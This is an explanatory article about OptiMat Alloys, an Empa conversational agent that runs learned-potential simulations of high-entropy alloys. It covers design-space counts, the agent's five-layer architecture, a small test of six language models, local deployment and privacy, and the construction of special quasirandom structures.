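# OptiMat Alloys, a conversational AI agent that runs simulations of multi-metal alloys

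## What Empa reported and why multi-metal alloys are hard to explore

OptiMat Alloys is a program that lets scientists request simulations of metal alloys by typing questions in ordinary language. Yang Hu and Vladyslav Turlo developed it at Empa, the Swiss Federal Laboratories for Materials Science and Technology. The program simulates high-entropy alloys, which consist of four or more metals in roughly equal shares. It computes their energy, density, stiffness and thermal behaviour, even for alloys that nobody has made. A language model reads the question and starts the simulation software, which calculates the results.

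Hu and Turlo described the system in *OptiMat Alloys* (2026), a preprint (a paper shared openly before journal publication) that they posted in April 2026 and revised on 1 May. On 7 September, GGBA, the investment-promotion agency of western Switzerland, included a few paragraphs on the program in *Empa in Thun splits into two labs for materials and metals* (2026), an article mostly about a reorganisation of the campus. Empa issued a press release, *Der digitale Materialwissenschaftler* (2026) ("The digital materials scientist"), on 17 November through the German-language science news service idw. The trade site AZoM ran the English text the next day as *Conversational AI Agent Automates Computational Simulations for Multi-Metal Alloy Discovery* (2026). On 22 November, the Swiss computing magazine Netzwoche reprinted the German release as *KI macht komplexe Legierungen zugänglicher* (2026),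 under the byline of Anna Ettlin of Empa.

So the November coverage is Empa's own text in two languages, and readers have to consult the preprint to learn how well the program works. No journal version had appeared by early December 2026. Hu and Turlo deposited their reference calculations in Materials Cloud, a public archive for computational materials science, and the only paper they link to is the preprint.

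Hu built and tested the program's tools, analysed the data and wrote the first draft; Turlo conceived the study and set up the agent framework. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the research through MARVEL, a national centre for computational materials design. The source code is open. OptiMat Alloys is meant to be the first of several such programs on a platform called OptiMat Chat. According to AZoM, the two researchers plan others for ceramics and metal oxides, and for amorphous materials, whose atoms have no regular order.

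### Alloys, crystals and the entropy of mixing

An alloy is a metal with other elements mixed into it, usually other metals. Bronze is copper with a little tin. Most alloys in use have one or two main metals, plus small additions that make the material harder or slower to rust, for example.

The atoms of a solid metal sit in a regular, repeating pattern, and three patterns account for most metals. In the face-centred cubic structure (FCC), atoms occupy the corners of a cube and the middle of each face. Copper and nickel have this structure. The body-centred cubic structure (BCC) has atoms at the corners of a cube and one in the middle, as in tungsten and in iron at room temperature. In the hexagonal close-packed structure (HCP), which cobalt and titanium adopt at room temperature, flat layers of atoms packed in a honeycomb-like pattern stack in an alternating sequence. The pattern affects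 how a metal responds to force. FCC metals tend to bend before they break, while many BCC metals are stronger but turn brittle in the cold.

When a second metal dissolves in the first, its atoms take over some of the sites in the crystal pattern, in no particular order. The result is called a solid solution. Two metals may instead separate into regions of different composition, or form a compound in which each metal has its own fixed sites. Such compounds are often brittle.

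In a high-entropy alloy, several metals share the sites of one crystal in comparable amounts, with no main metal for the others to dissolve in. AZoM reports that researchers are considering these alloys for structural and high-temperature parts, coatings, catalysts, and electronic or magnetic components. The name comes from an argument about why a crystal containing so many metals should be stable.

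Suppose that N atoms of several metals occupy N sites. The number of different ways to arrange them is W = N! / (N₁! N₂! ...), where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of atoms of each metal. Boltzmann's formula S = k ln W turns that number into an entropy. For one mole of atoms, with x₁, x₂ and so on as the shares of the metals, Stirling's approximation for large factorials reduces the expression to

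S = −R Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole and kelvin (J/mol/K). For n metals in equal shares this is simply R ln n. Four equal parts give 11.5 J/mol/K. A bronze with nine copper atoms to each tin atom reaches only 2.7.

Entropy matters because an alloy's most stable state is the one with the lowest free energy, G = H − TS, where H is the enthalpy (here, roughly the energy of the atoms), T the absolute temperature and S the entropy. The hotter the alloy, the more the mixing entropy favours the solid solution. For four metals in equal parts, TS is 17.3 kilojoules per mole at 1,500 kelvin, or about 179 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom), the unit used for most simulation results. At room temperature it falls to 36 meV/atom. A solid solution that is stable in the furnace can therefore become unstable on cooling, yet survive because atoms in a cold metal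 hardly move.

Jien-Wei Yeh's and Brian Cantor's research groups independently proposed in 2004 that alloys of many metals in equal shares could form single solid solutions. The entropy of mixing became the standard explanation, though it is incomplete. Going from four equal metals to eight raises the entropy by half, from 11.5 to 17.3 J/mol/K, but the number of different pairs of metals rises from 6 to 28, and each pair might tend to form a compound or separate. Adding metals therefore doesn't guarantee a uniform crystal. Whether one forms also depends on which metals are mixed, which the entropy formula doesn't take into account. Their effect enters through the energy H, which has to be measured or computed for each mixture.

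Definitions of high-entropy alloys vary. One common definition requires an entropy of at least R ln 5, which no four-metal alloy can reach. Another requires at least R, which an alloy of four metals in equal parts exceeds. Empa includes alloys of four or more metals. Hu and Turlo mostly use the wider term "multi-principal element alloy", which also covers four or more elements but has no entropy requirement.

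### How many alloys there are

"There are an extremely large number of possible combinations," Hu told Empa's press office, as AZoM quotes it. The preprint quantifies this for 67 metallic elements. Ignoring proportions, the number of ways to choose k of them is the binomial coefficient C(67, k), which gives 2,211 pairs, 766,480 sets of four and about 9.66 million sets of five.

Each set allows many recipes. If the shares vary in steps of 1%, choosing a recipe is like cutting a row of 100 units into k non-empty pieces. The k − 1 cuts can go in any of the 99 gaps between units, with at most one cut per gap, so each set has C(99, k − 1) recipes.

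| Metals in the alloy | Sets from 67 metals | Recipes per set at 1% steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,211 | 99 | 218,889 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 4,851 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 766,480 | 156,849 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 9,657,648 | 3,764,376 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ |

These totals include recipes that nobody would call high-entropy alloys, such as 97% iron with 1% each of three other metals. A common rule allows each metal between 5% and 35%, which leaves 11,461 recipes for each set of four metals, or 8.8 billion in all. A laboratory testing one every second would need about 280 years. Excluding expensive or toxic metals shortens the list further, but twenty acceptable metals still give 4,845 sets of four and 15,504 sets of five.

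To see how much of this space researchers already know, Hu and Turlo went through 16 databases of Thermo-Calc, a commercial program that calculates which phases (distinct crystalline or liquid forms) an alloy contains at a given temperature. Specialists fill such databases set by set. They fit an energy formula for each phase to measurements and computed energies, and call the finished fit an assessment. As of October 2025, the assessments covered 98.8% of the pairs and 0.0009% of the sets of four, or about seven of the 766,480. Hu and Turlo found only one assessed set of five, the Cantor alloy (cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel).

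The drop from 98.8% to almost nothing somewhat overstates how little is known. Programs such as Thermo-Calc routinely extrapolate from assessed pairs and triples to larger sets, so they can still make predictions for an unassessed set of four metals. But those predictions aren't fitted to data on the four metals together, and for nearly all sets of four, no one has checked how accurate they are.

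Experiments have covered even less of the space. Hu and Turlo cite a figure of about 1,000 tested compositions, across alloys of four to ten elements, but it comes from a 2019 paper and is probably too low by now. *Expanded dataset of mechanical properties and observed phases of multi-principal element alloys*, a separate compilation, has mechanical measurements for 630 alloys, which is the same order of magnitude. Even ten times as many would be a tiny fraction of the billions in the table.

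Public repositories of computed materials together hold millions of entries, but Hu and Turlo estimate that the best known, the Materials Project, covers less than 0.01% of possible alloy compositions. They also object that repositories contain only what someone has already computed, so a metallurgist considering a new set of metals will usually find nothing there.

### The figure of 10⁵⁴

Hu and Turlo write that there are up to 10⁵⁴ candidate alloys of eight metals at 1% steps, the largest number in the preprint. The direct count in the last row of the table, C(67, 8) × C(99, 7), is about 10²⁰. The difference, a factor of 10³⁴, is far too large to be due to rounding.

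The main text gives no formula for 10⁵⁴ and refers to Supplementary Section S1.2 for the count. The method there may differ from the direct one, but it is hard to see which method could produce 10⁵⁴. Treating the same eight metals in a different order as a different alloy multiplies the direct result by 40,320, to about 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Starting from all 118 elements instead of 67 metals gives 10²². Counting every mixture of any number of the 67 metals on the 1% grid, which includes all the eight-metal alloys, gives C(166, 66), or about 2 × 10⁴⁷. So 10⁵⁴ cannot be the number of distinct eight-metal compositions on that grid. Reaching it with eight metals would require steps of about one part in seven million.

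The figure of 10⁵⁴ is either a mistake or a count of something other than compositions, so it isn't a reliable size for the design space. This matters little to Hu and Turlo's argument, which requires only more compositions than any laboratory could test, and 10²⁰ is enough. Totals of this kind are generally imprecise. Dierk Raabe's website, in *Compositionally complex and High Entropy Alloys via physics-informed artificial intelligence*, puts the number of "chemically meaningful" combinations of elements at roughly 10⁸⁰ and the number of materials in industrial use at about 10⁴, but the first number depends entirely on what counts as a separate combination.

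Two alloys that differ by 1% in one metal mostly behave alike, except near a boundary where the crystal structure changes, so a few dozen well-chosen recipes might describe a set of four metals quite well. This is another reason to measure the task by the 766,480 sets rather than the 10¹¹ recipes. The number of sets is also small enough that computing speed and who picks the sets begin to matter.

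### Computing an alloy before making it

The standard way to compute the energy of a group of atoms is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that needs no measurements of the alloy. These energies can be used to work out how far apart the atoms sit, how strongly the crystal resists deformation, and which of two crystal structures has the lower energy. The computing time for conventional DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes eight times as long. This is a bigger problem for high-entropy alloys than for ordinary compounds, because a realistic random mixture needs many atoms. A block of eight atoms with four metals has only two atoms of each, and hardly any arrangement of them looks random. Hu and Turlo still regard DFT as essential for electronic, optical and magnetic properties, and they want to use it to check candidates in the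 final stage.

Simulations run faster if they leave out the electrons and use a potential, a formula that gives the energy directly from the positions of the atoms. Physicists have fitted potentials by hand for decades, one combination of elements at a time. Hu and Turlo note that these hand-fitted potentials mostly do not exist for alloys of four or five metals, and each new combination would need its own fitting and testing. A learned potential is a neural network trained on many DFT calculations to give similar results much faster. Some of these networks are "universal", meaning that a single one covers most of the periodic table, so a user can ask about four metals that no one has combined before. OptiMat Alloys uses universal potentials from three families, named ORB, NequIP and MACE. They are accurate enough for rough comparisons between alloys, but they also reproduce errors in the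 DFT calculations they were trained on.

Even with fast potentials, a metallurgist still has to build the block of atoms, choose the settings, run several programs in the right order and recognise a bad result. Turlo says in the text that AZoM carried that colleagues who work in the laboratory are too busy to master such software. OptiMat Alloys puts an AI agent between the user and the simulation programs. The agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools. Hu and Turlo count about twenty agents for materials science and chemistry that had appeared since 2023. They see their own contribution mainly in a database that keeps every result, easy installation and built-in estimates of uncertainty.

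They also estimate that only 5–15% of potential contributors of new data can program, and that a conversational tool would raise the share who can take part to 85–95%. The main text cites no survey for either range. Such a tool could plausibly increase participation, but the preprint reports no trial with experimentalists who had not used such software before, so it is unclear how many would adopt it or ask it sensible questions.

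### What the program is for

Hu and Turlo built the program for exploration, screening and generating hypotheses. They meant it to rank competing crystal structures, find trends as the composition changes, and flag candidates that deserve a full DFT study or an experiment. They do not intend it for "definitive phase diagram prediction or quantitative thermodynamic assessment".

A phase diagram shows which phases are stable at each composition and temperature. To draw one, a researcher has to compare the solid solution with everything else the same atoms could form, including ordered compounds and mixtures of two or more phases. OptiMat Alloys computes random solid solutions in a structure that the user names: FCC, BCC, HCP, or the rarer simple cubic or diamond. If FCC has a lower energy than BCC, it is the more stable of the two, but a compound left out of the comparison might have a lower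 energy than both. The real alloy would then tend to decompose into something the user had not asked about.

Turlo cautions, GGBA reports, that the data are starting points for expert interpretation and for planning experiments, and should not stand alone as publishable results. "Screening" therefore describes the agent's work better than "discovery", the stronger word that AZoM uses in its headline and that Hu and Turlo use when they introduce the agent. The case studies in the preprint begin with alloys that other laboratories had already made and measured.

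## How a typed question becomes a simulation

GGBA reports that the scientific results in OptiMat Alloys come from connected tools, databases and validated procedures, not from the language model alone. On its own, a language model can give an alloy a plausible stiffness value that nobody has calculated or measured.

### The five layers

Hu and Turlo wrote the program in Python and arranged it in five layers. The user sees only the top layer, a chat page in a web browser. The page shows text, tables, interactive charts, pictures of the crystal and progress indicators, which are useful because an answer can take from seconds to hours.

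The agent layer sits beneath the chat page and contains a single AI agent, "Scientist". Scientist consists of a language model and AutoGen, an open-source framework that passes messages between the model and other software. The agent can use a model through OpenRouter, an online service that offers models from many companies, or Ollama, which runs openly available models on the user's own machine or on Ollama's servers.

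The next layer, tools, has seven functions that the language model can call. These functions build alloys, calculate their properties and search the database. One repeats a finished calculation with a different learned potential, and another compiles a report with figures, data files and a bibliography of the methods.

The tools start the computational procedures in the fourth layer. These procedures arrange the atoms to imitate a random mixture, shift them until the forces on them are nearly zero (a step called relaxation) and calculate the properties. The bottom layer is a database that stores each structure under its own identifier, with a record of how the program computed it. Because the layers are separate, Hu and Turlo can reuse parts of them in the agents they plan for other materials.

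### From question to answer

Suppose a user types, "How stiff is an alloy of equal parts cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel?" The language model receives this question along with the system prompt (standing instructions from the developers), descriptions of the seven tools and the conversation so far. It first checks whether the request is within the program's scope. This one is, but a question about a plastic would not be.

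The agent then searches the database for an alloy with nearly the same composition, the same crystal structure and the same number of atoms. If it finds one, it returns the stored result instead of running a simulation. Hu and Turlo demonstrated this by asking the agent to compare the cobalt-chromium-iron-nickel alloy with a six-metal alloy that also contains molybdenum and tungsten. The agent found both, averaged ten stored versions of each and displayed their elastic properties side by side.

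If the database has no match, the agent checks whether it has everything it needs. The user in this example named the metals and their proportions but not the crystal structure. The same four metals would have a different stiffness in an FCC crystal than in a BCC one, and no default would be right for every alloy, so the agent asks the user, who answers "FCC".

The model makes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the construction tool and gives its inputs, here four metals at 25% each in the FCC structure. It doesn't write any simulation code. The program runs the tool, which builds and relaxes the alloy and returns a summary with the new structure's identifier. The model then passes that identifier to the tool that computes stiffness. The sequence of calls depends on the question, and if the user had wanted only the density, the first call would have been enough.

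A simulation can also fail or give an unphysical result. The agent is then supposed to tell the user and may suggest another approach. The code catches some problems automatically. For instance, it marks a structure as stable only if at least 90% of the atoms are still in the crystal pattern the user requested. The language model or the user has to notice any problems these checks miss.

When the calculations succeed, the model writes the answer, adds an interpretation and ends with a follow-up question, as the system prompt requires.

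Parts of this sequence are instructions that the model could ignore, such as the rule in the prompt to search the database before calculating. The construction tool always builds a new structure when called, even if the database already holds the same alloy. A model that skipped the search would waste a few minutes of computing time, but the result would still be valid. Mistakes inside the simulation would be more serious, and Hu and Turlo give the model much less freedom there.

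### What the language model may decide

Turlo told Empa's press office, as quoted by AZoM, that the agent uses the simulation tools "according to the best-practice protocols". To ensure this, Hu and Turlo wrote the protocols into the tools, so the model can start a procedure and supply its inputs but cannot rearrange the steps.

The construction tool has to choose a block of atoms, called a supercell, that comes close to the requested proportions, contains about the right number of atoms and isn't too long and thin. These aims conflict. In a block of 48 atoms, for example, each atom makes up 2.1% of the alloy, so the tool cannot build a mixture with exactly 1% molybdenum. The language model passes the composition to the tool, which uses numerical optimisation to find the best compromise. If the model chose the block itself, it might pick a poor shape, and the error would be hard to notice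 because the resulting energy would look normal.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Metals, proportions and crystal structure | The user; the agent asks if one is missing |
| Which tools to call, and in which order | The language model |
| Which learned potential to use | The user, in the settings; the model can switch on request |
| Approximate size of the supercell | The user, in the settings (about 48, 500 or 2,048 atoms) |
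| How long to search for a random-looking arrangement | A default, which the model can change |
| How small the forces must become | A default, which the model can change |
| Initial spacing of the atoms | An estimate from the pure metals, unless the user gives a value |
| Stages of the relaxation | The code |
| Wording and interpretation of the answer | The language model |

The language model can affect the numbers by changing or keeping the adjustable defaults. Hu and Turlo write that the program by default tries one million arrangements when it looks for a random-looking one, though their methods section gives ten million. They consider one million adequate for up to four elements and warn that alloys with more, such as a six-metal alloy, may need far more attempts. An experimentalist who has never run such a simulation is unlikely to know to raise the number, which leaves it to the language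 model. If the model also keeps the default, the atoms may be less well mixed than they should be, and a reader of the answer would probably not notice.

The model can also save time by loosening the force threshold at which the relaxation stops. The relaxation normally continues until the force on every atom is below 0.001 electronvolts per ångström (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), which Hu and Turlo call unnecessarily strict for a quick comparison of many compositions. Each tool accepts only values within set limits. When the user changes a setting on the web page, the program adds a note to the conversation so that the model uses the current value.

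Hu and Turlo also give the model only a summary of the simulation output. The raw output goes straight to the database and the web page. This is partly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. That limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A supercell of 500 atoms has 1,500 coordinates, and the relaxation can run for up to 1,000 steps, so a full record could contain 1.5 million numbers, most of them several tokens long. The largest context windows that Hu and Turlo mention hold about a million tokens.

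Keeping the data out of the language model also prevents the model from corrupting it, for example by dropping a digit when copying a long list of numbers. The model can still misquote a result in its written answer, so users should compare important figures with the stored ones.

### Why one agent

Hu and Turlo use a single agent in OptiMat Alloys. Many earlier systems for science used several agents that talked to one another. One drew up a plan, another criticised it and others ran the software. AutoGen was designed for such conversations, but Hu and Turlo argue that using several agents mostly made up for weaknesses that language models no longer have.

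Early models answered in one pass, without first working through the problem. They often made up facts or planned badly, so a second agent had to check the first. They also had short context windows and tended to miss instructions in long texts. Splitting the job gave each agent less text to process. Newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers have trained them specifically to follow instructions and call tools. Their context windows are also long enough for the whole job.

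A single agent is also easier to debug. If it picks the wrong tool, the fault must be in the model, the system prompt or the tool descriptions. With five agents, a developer would first have to find out which one introduced the error and whether another should have caught it.

This argument is reasonable for a program with seven tools and short sequences of calls, but Hu and Turlo don't test it directly. The main text contains no comparison between their agent and a multi-agent version on the same requests. The design also has no second agent to review the written interpretation, which is a drawback because Hu and Turlo found the model drawing contradictory conclusions from correct numbers.

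### The test of six language models

Because OptiMat Alloys uses only one agent, much depends on the language model behind it. Hu and Turlo compared six models on ten tasks, of which seven were ordinary operations and three tested error handling. The tasks measured whether a model called the tools properly, not whether the simulations were accurate.

| Language model | Type | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
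| GLM-4.5-Air | Reasoning | 95 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Reasoning | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conventional | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 90 |

The main text gives no score for the sixth model. It describes GPT-4.1 as the strongest of the models without reasoning, so the sixth was probably another such model that did no better.

Hu and Turlo trace the gap between GPT-4.1 and the three leading models mainly to E1, one of the error-handling tasks. Every structure in the database has a random 32-character identifier. In E1, the user gives only part of an identifier, which isn't enough to tell which structure they mean. The model should ask the user to clarify instead of calling a tool straight away.

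Such a mix-up could easily happen. Each character of an identifier can take 16 values, so only 256 two-character beginnings are possible. The developers' database held 491 structures in April 2026, an average of nearly two per beginning. This is sensible to test because a model that guessed could return the stiffness of the wrong alloy, and the number would look credible.

Hu and Turlo conclude that reasoning helps a model to stop and ask, and that size matters too. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons, but it has 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while each of the leading three has more than 100 billion. Both conclusions are plausible, but ten tasks are too few to establish either. If every task carries ten points, a five-point gap is half of one task. If a model passes nine of ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%.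 A tester would need roughly 430 independent tasks per model to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one, and would still miss the difference one time in five.

The models also received different prompts. GPT-OSS-20B reached 90 only after Hu and Turlo had written detailed rules for choosing and combining tools, whereas the larger reasoning models needed only a short prompt. Its score therefore partly reflects their work on the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons, also tied with GPT-4.1, which doesn't, so the results cannot show that reasoning is the decisive factor.

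A real difference of five points would still matter, because the chance of an error grows with each call. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a request with three calls succeeds 86% of the time. At 90% per call, the figure drops to 73%.

Much stronger models have overtaken all five since the test, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, and someone installing the program now would do better to try a current model. Hu and Turlo anticipated this and let users change the language model in the settings. But replacing a model isn't always simple. In *KadiAssistant*, Cierpka, Islam and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe an AI agent that searches research data. The two language models they tried behaved very differently with the same prompt, and they developed their system for only one of them, GPT-OSS-120B.

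### What newer tests have found

Hu and Turlo complained in spring 2026 that their field had no common test for AI agents. Several tests have appeared since, and they suggest which kinds of errors OptiMat Alloys' design can prevent.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (July 2026) tests agents on their use of PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are based on 21 expert-validated simulations. To answer one, an agent has to set up a simulation, run it and extract a particular number from the output. Whether access to the program helped depended on how capable the language model was, and this held for models from different companies. In some cases, the repeated exchange between model and program itself caused errors. OptiMat Alloys avoids some of this risk because its language model neither writes input files nor searches through raw output, though the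 model still has to choose the right tool and inputs.

*CompMat-Bench* (2026) followed in October, with 94 tasks from 15 peer-reviewed studies in computational materials science. It grades answers by fixed rules, such as how far a number may deviate from the correct one, without using a language model as a judge. Agents built on different language models lacked the same unwritten knowledge about how to operate scientific software. Switching models may therefore not supply that knowledge, but ready-made tools can, because their developers have put it into the code.

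Agents in *CompMat-Bench* also commonly missed anomalies in their own results that an experienced researcher would have noticed, and this failure is harder to prevent. The automatic checks in OptiMat Alloys cover known problems, such as a crystal that has lost its structure, but an energy that is wrong for an unexpected reason could pass all of them. This weakness matters more in a program for people who don't run simulations themselves, because they are also less likely to spot the anomaly.

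A third work, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), deals with atomic layer deposition, a way of growing films one layer of atoms at a time. It recommends a test tailored to the particular tool as a first step in finding out whether AI can operate it. Hu and Turlo's ten tasks are a very small test of this kind. They could expand it to several hundred requests without waiting for simulations by having the tools return stored results. The atomic-layer study similarly replaces the real tool with a virtual approximation in some cases, and *CompMat-Bench* also avoids computationally demanding simulations during grading.

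### Running the language model locally

Hu and Turlo distribute the program as a Docker container, a package that includes the other software it needs, so a single command installs it. They recommend GPT-OSS-120B on Ollama's servers as the default language model. To use those servers, a user has to register for a free access key, which allows a limited number of requests per day. The container also includes an Ollama server for people who want to run a model on their own machine.

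In the first local tests, a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, about 13 gigabytes in size, scored only 75 out of 100 with its default context window of 4,096 tokens. The instructions and tool descriptions took up roughly 3,600 tokens, or about 87% of the window by Hu and Turlo's figures. That left around 500 tokens, some 370 English words, for the user's questions, the tool results and the answers, which might be enough for one question but not for a longer conversation. On a laptop whose graphics processor had only 4 gigabytes of memory, the model had to run on the main processor and took minutes to produce each reply.

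Hu and Turlo fixed this on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics processor by enlarging the window to 32,768 tokens, which is now the program's default. The same instructions fill about 11% of the larger window, and conversations with several turns work again. The change uses 0.8 gigabytes more graphics memory. The main text describes this improvement but doesn't give a new score out of 100.

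It is less clear how well the rest of the program runs alongside the language model, which takes up about 13 of the 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and leaves little for the learned potentials. One of these, a large version of NequIP, uses up all the memory of a 16-gigabyte graphics processor by itself at 1,372 atoms. The program could unload the language model while a simulation runs, but the main text doesn't explain how the two share the memory.

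The preprint is also inconsistent about local use. One passage says a 16-gigabyte processor is enough to run everything locally. Another says tool calling is less reliable without a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's A100 or H100, and the discussion section describes local use as suitable for simple, single questions. The passages may come from different drafts. A laboratory that wants to work locally should test the system on its typical requests before relying on it.

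### What leaves the user's computer

OptiMat Alloys' chat page, simulation software and database run on the user's computer, but in the recommended set-up the language model runs on someone else's servers. Empa's German press release, on idw, describes the system as a kind of ChatGPT for materials that runs on the user's computer, and the English version, on AZoM, mentions an "AI materials scientist" that researchers can download. Both descriptions are accurate for every part except the remotely hosted language model.

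The remote model has to receive the user's questions, the earlier conversation and the summaries that the tools return. Raw output bypasses the model, so it stays local. But the recipe is often the sensitive part of an alloy project, and a metallurgist who asks about a particular six-metal mixture reveals its proportions. A series of questions can also reveal what the mixture is for.

Cierpka and colleagues, who considered this problem for research data in general, cite a study of six American providers of language models, all of which trained on users' chats by default. The providers offered limited ways to opt out and kept chats for long periods, in some cases indefinitely. Those findings may not apply to the services OptiMat Alloys uses, since companies often have different terms for software that connects to a model directly. A laboratory would have to check the terms of Ollama or OpenRouter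 and, if it uses OpenRouter, also the terms of the company that runs the chosen model.

To keep unpublished data within their own organisation, Cierpka and colleagues run GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Hu and Turlo recommend, on a single A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An institute with such a processor could connect OptiMat Alloys to it and use the recommended model without sending any data outside. Laboratories without one can run the somewhat less reliable GPT-OSS-20B on a 16-gigabyte card. Using the free cloud service reveals little when the alloy is well known, such as cobalt-chromium-iron-nickel, but the local model is safer for a composition that a company hopes to patent.

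## Building a virtual alloy and computing its properties

Hu and Turlo demonstrated the program on a tungsten-rich BCC alloy of six metals, using a supercell of just 54 atoms. The construction tool had to round each metal's share to a whole number of atoms.

| Metal | Target | Target × 54 | Atoms | Share in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 7.6% | 4.10 | 4 | 7.4% |
| Chromium | 19.3% | 10.42 | 10 | 18.5% |
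| Iron | 8.4% | 4.54 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Molybdenum | 20.7% | 11.18 | 11 | 20.4% |
| Nickel | 9.1% | 4.91 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Tungsten | 34.9% | 18.85 | 19 | 35.2% |

The result, Co4Cr10Fe5Mo11Ni5W19, is within one percentage point of every target, although it contains about a tenth more iron than the recipe. Rounding each metal separately doesn't always give the right total. For the preprint's other six-metal alloy, which is rich in cobalt and nickel, it would give 56 atoms instead of 54. The shares that Hu and Turlo report for that alloy match a common remedy, which is to round every number down and then give the spare atoms to the metals that lost the largest fractions.

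The BCC block has 54 atoms because it is made of 3 × 3 × 3 cubes with two atoms each. FCC cubes hold four atoms, and Hu and Turlo used 48 atoms when they computed the same alloy as an FCC crystal for comparison. The same rounding would give the FCC block 8.3% iron and 8.3% nickel, while the BCC block has 9.3% of each, so the two blocks would differ slightly in composition as well as structure. At the default size of about 500 atoms, one atom is 0.2% of the alloy, and the mismatch nearly disappears.

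The program treats the supercell as if it repeated endlessly in every direction, so each atom has copies of itself in the neighbouring supercells. In a small or narrow supercell, these copies are close enough to distort the result. The most compact 48-atom FCC supercell made of whole cubes measures 2 × 2 × 3 cubes. Along either of its two shorter edges, the atoms one cube to the left and right of a given atom are copies of each other. The construction tool favours compact supercells to limit this distortion.

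### Imitating a random mixture

The tool next assigns a metal to each site. The 54 atoms of the tungsten-rich alloy can be arranged in about 4 × 10³⁴ ways. Picking one of these arrangements at random is a poor way to model a random alloy in a small block. For example, a 48-atom block of CoCrFeNi (equal parts cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel) has 12 atoms of each metal. In an FCC crystal, each atom has 12 nearest neighbours, so an ideal random mixture would have 12 × 12 × ¼ = 36 neighbouring pairs of cobalt and chromium. A random arrangement typically misses that number by about five, or 13%. In a block of 2,048 atoms, the typical error is 2%.

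The usual solution is a special quasirandom structure (SQS), a small supercell in which the atoms imitate the statistics of a random mixture as closely as possible. *Multicomponent multisublattice alloys, nonconfigurational entropy and other additions* (2009) defines it as the best approximation to the disordered alloy that a repeating block of a given size allows. To find one, OptiMat Alloys minimises

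Φ = Σ wₛ (Π_actual(s) − Π_random(s))²

The sum runs over neighbour shells s, groups of sites at the same distance from an atom. In an FCC crystal the nearest shell has 12 sites and the next has 6. The pair correlation Π(s) is a number that describes which metals are neighbours in that shell. For an alloy of two metals, *Thermodynamic properties of binary HCP solution phases from special quasirandom structures* (2007) assigns +1 to every atom of one metal and −1 to every atom of the other, multiplies the two values in each pair and averages over all pairs. In a random mixture with equal shares, like and unlike pairs are equally common, so Π is 0. If all neighbours were unlike, Π would be −1. The difference is squared so that deviations in either direction add to the sum. Hu and Turlo give near neighbours more influence by setting the weight wₛ to 1 for the nearest shell and 0.5 for the next.

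Four metals form ten kinds of pair and six metals form 21, so one correlation per shell no longer describes the mixture. Hu and Turlo cite an open-source library that counts each kind separately. According to its documentation, sqsgenerator's *under the hood*, the library computes for metals A and B

α = 1 − N_AB / (N M x_A x_B)

where N_AB is the number of A–B pairs in the shell, N the number of atoms, M the number of sites in the shell, and x_A and x_B the shares of the two metals. The denominator is the count for a random mixture, 36 in the example above. This α is the Warren–Cowley parameter. It is 0 in a random mixture, negative if A and B are neighbours more often than by chance, and positive if they are neighbours less often. The library adds up the absolute deviations from the target, whereas the formula in the preprint squares them, which penalises one large miss more heavily than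 several small ones.

The search works by trial, and even ten million attempts cover only a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10³⁴ arrangements. Many arrangements score equally well, so the search doesn't have to find a single best one. Each run produces a different arrangement, and Hu and Turlo usually average over 15 of them in their case studies.

Their criterion is fairly loose, covering only pairs in two shells. The 2007 work on HCP alloys describes 16-atom blocks of two metals in equal shares that match a random mixture out to the fifth shell, though this gets harder with more metals. sqsgenerator's *How to use sqsgen?* notes that using more shells would also reduce the number of tied arrangements. For the best results, the 2009 work recommends also matching groups of three or more atoms. A block can have the right number of tungsten pairs and still contain too many triangles of tungsten atoms.

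The search matters less as the block gets larger. Lebeda, Drahokoupil and colleagues (2025) examined this in *SimplySQS* for a ceramic in which lead and strontium share one set of sites. By their measure, random filling was good enough in a block with 343 shared sites. Alloys of four or more metals probably need more sites, because each kind of pair is rarer. The search therefore adds little in OptiMat Alloys' largest blocks, which have about 2,048 atoms, but the blocks of 48 and 54 atoms need it.

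### Letting the atoms settle

The tool also needs a starting size for the block. It uses Vegard's law, a rule of thumb from 1921 that averages the lattice constants of the pure metals:

a = Σ xᵢ aᵢ

The lattice constant is the edge length of the repeating cube. For a BCC alloy of half chromium (2.88 Å) and half tungsten (3.16 Å), the estimated lattice constant is the average, 3.02 Å. The elements' lattice constants must all be for the same structure, even for metals that never adopt it in nature. Hu and Turlo therefore computed them in advance for the elements in all five structures, separately for each learned potential.

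Relaxation then corrects the estimate. A learned potential supplies the forces on the atoms, and an algorithm called FIRE moves the atoms along those forces toward lower energy. Whenever the atoms start moving toward higher energy, FIRE stops them and restarts with smaller steps. It adjusts the volume of the block at the same time.

The program relaxes the block in two stages, first on the graphics processor until no force exceeds 0.01 eV/Å, then on the main processor until none exceeds 0.001 eV/Å. Graphics processors are fast, but their arithmetic introduces small numerical errors that matter when the forces are nearly zero. Each stage stops after at most 500 steps, even if the forces are still above its threshold.

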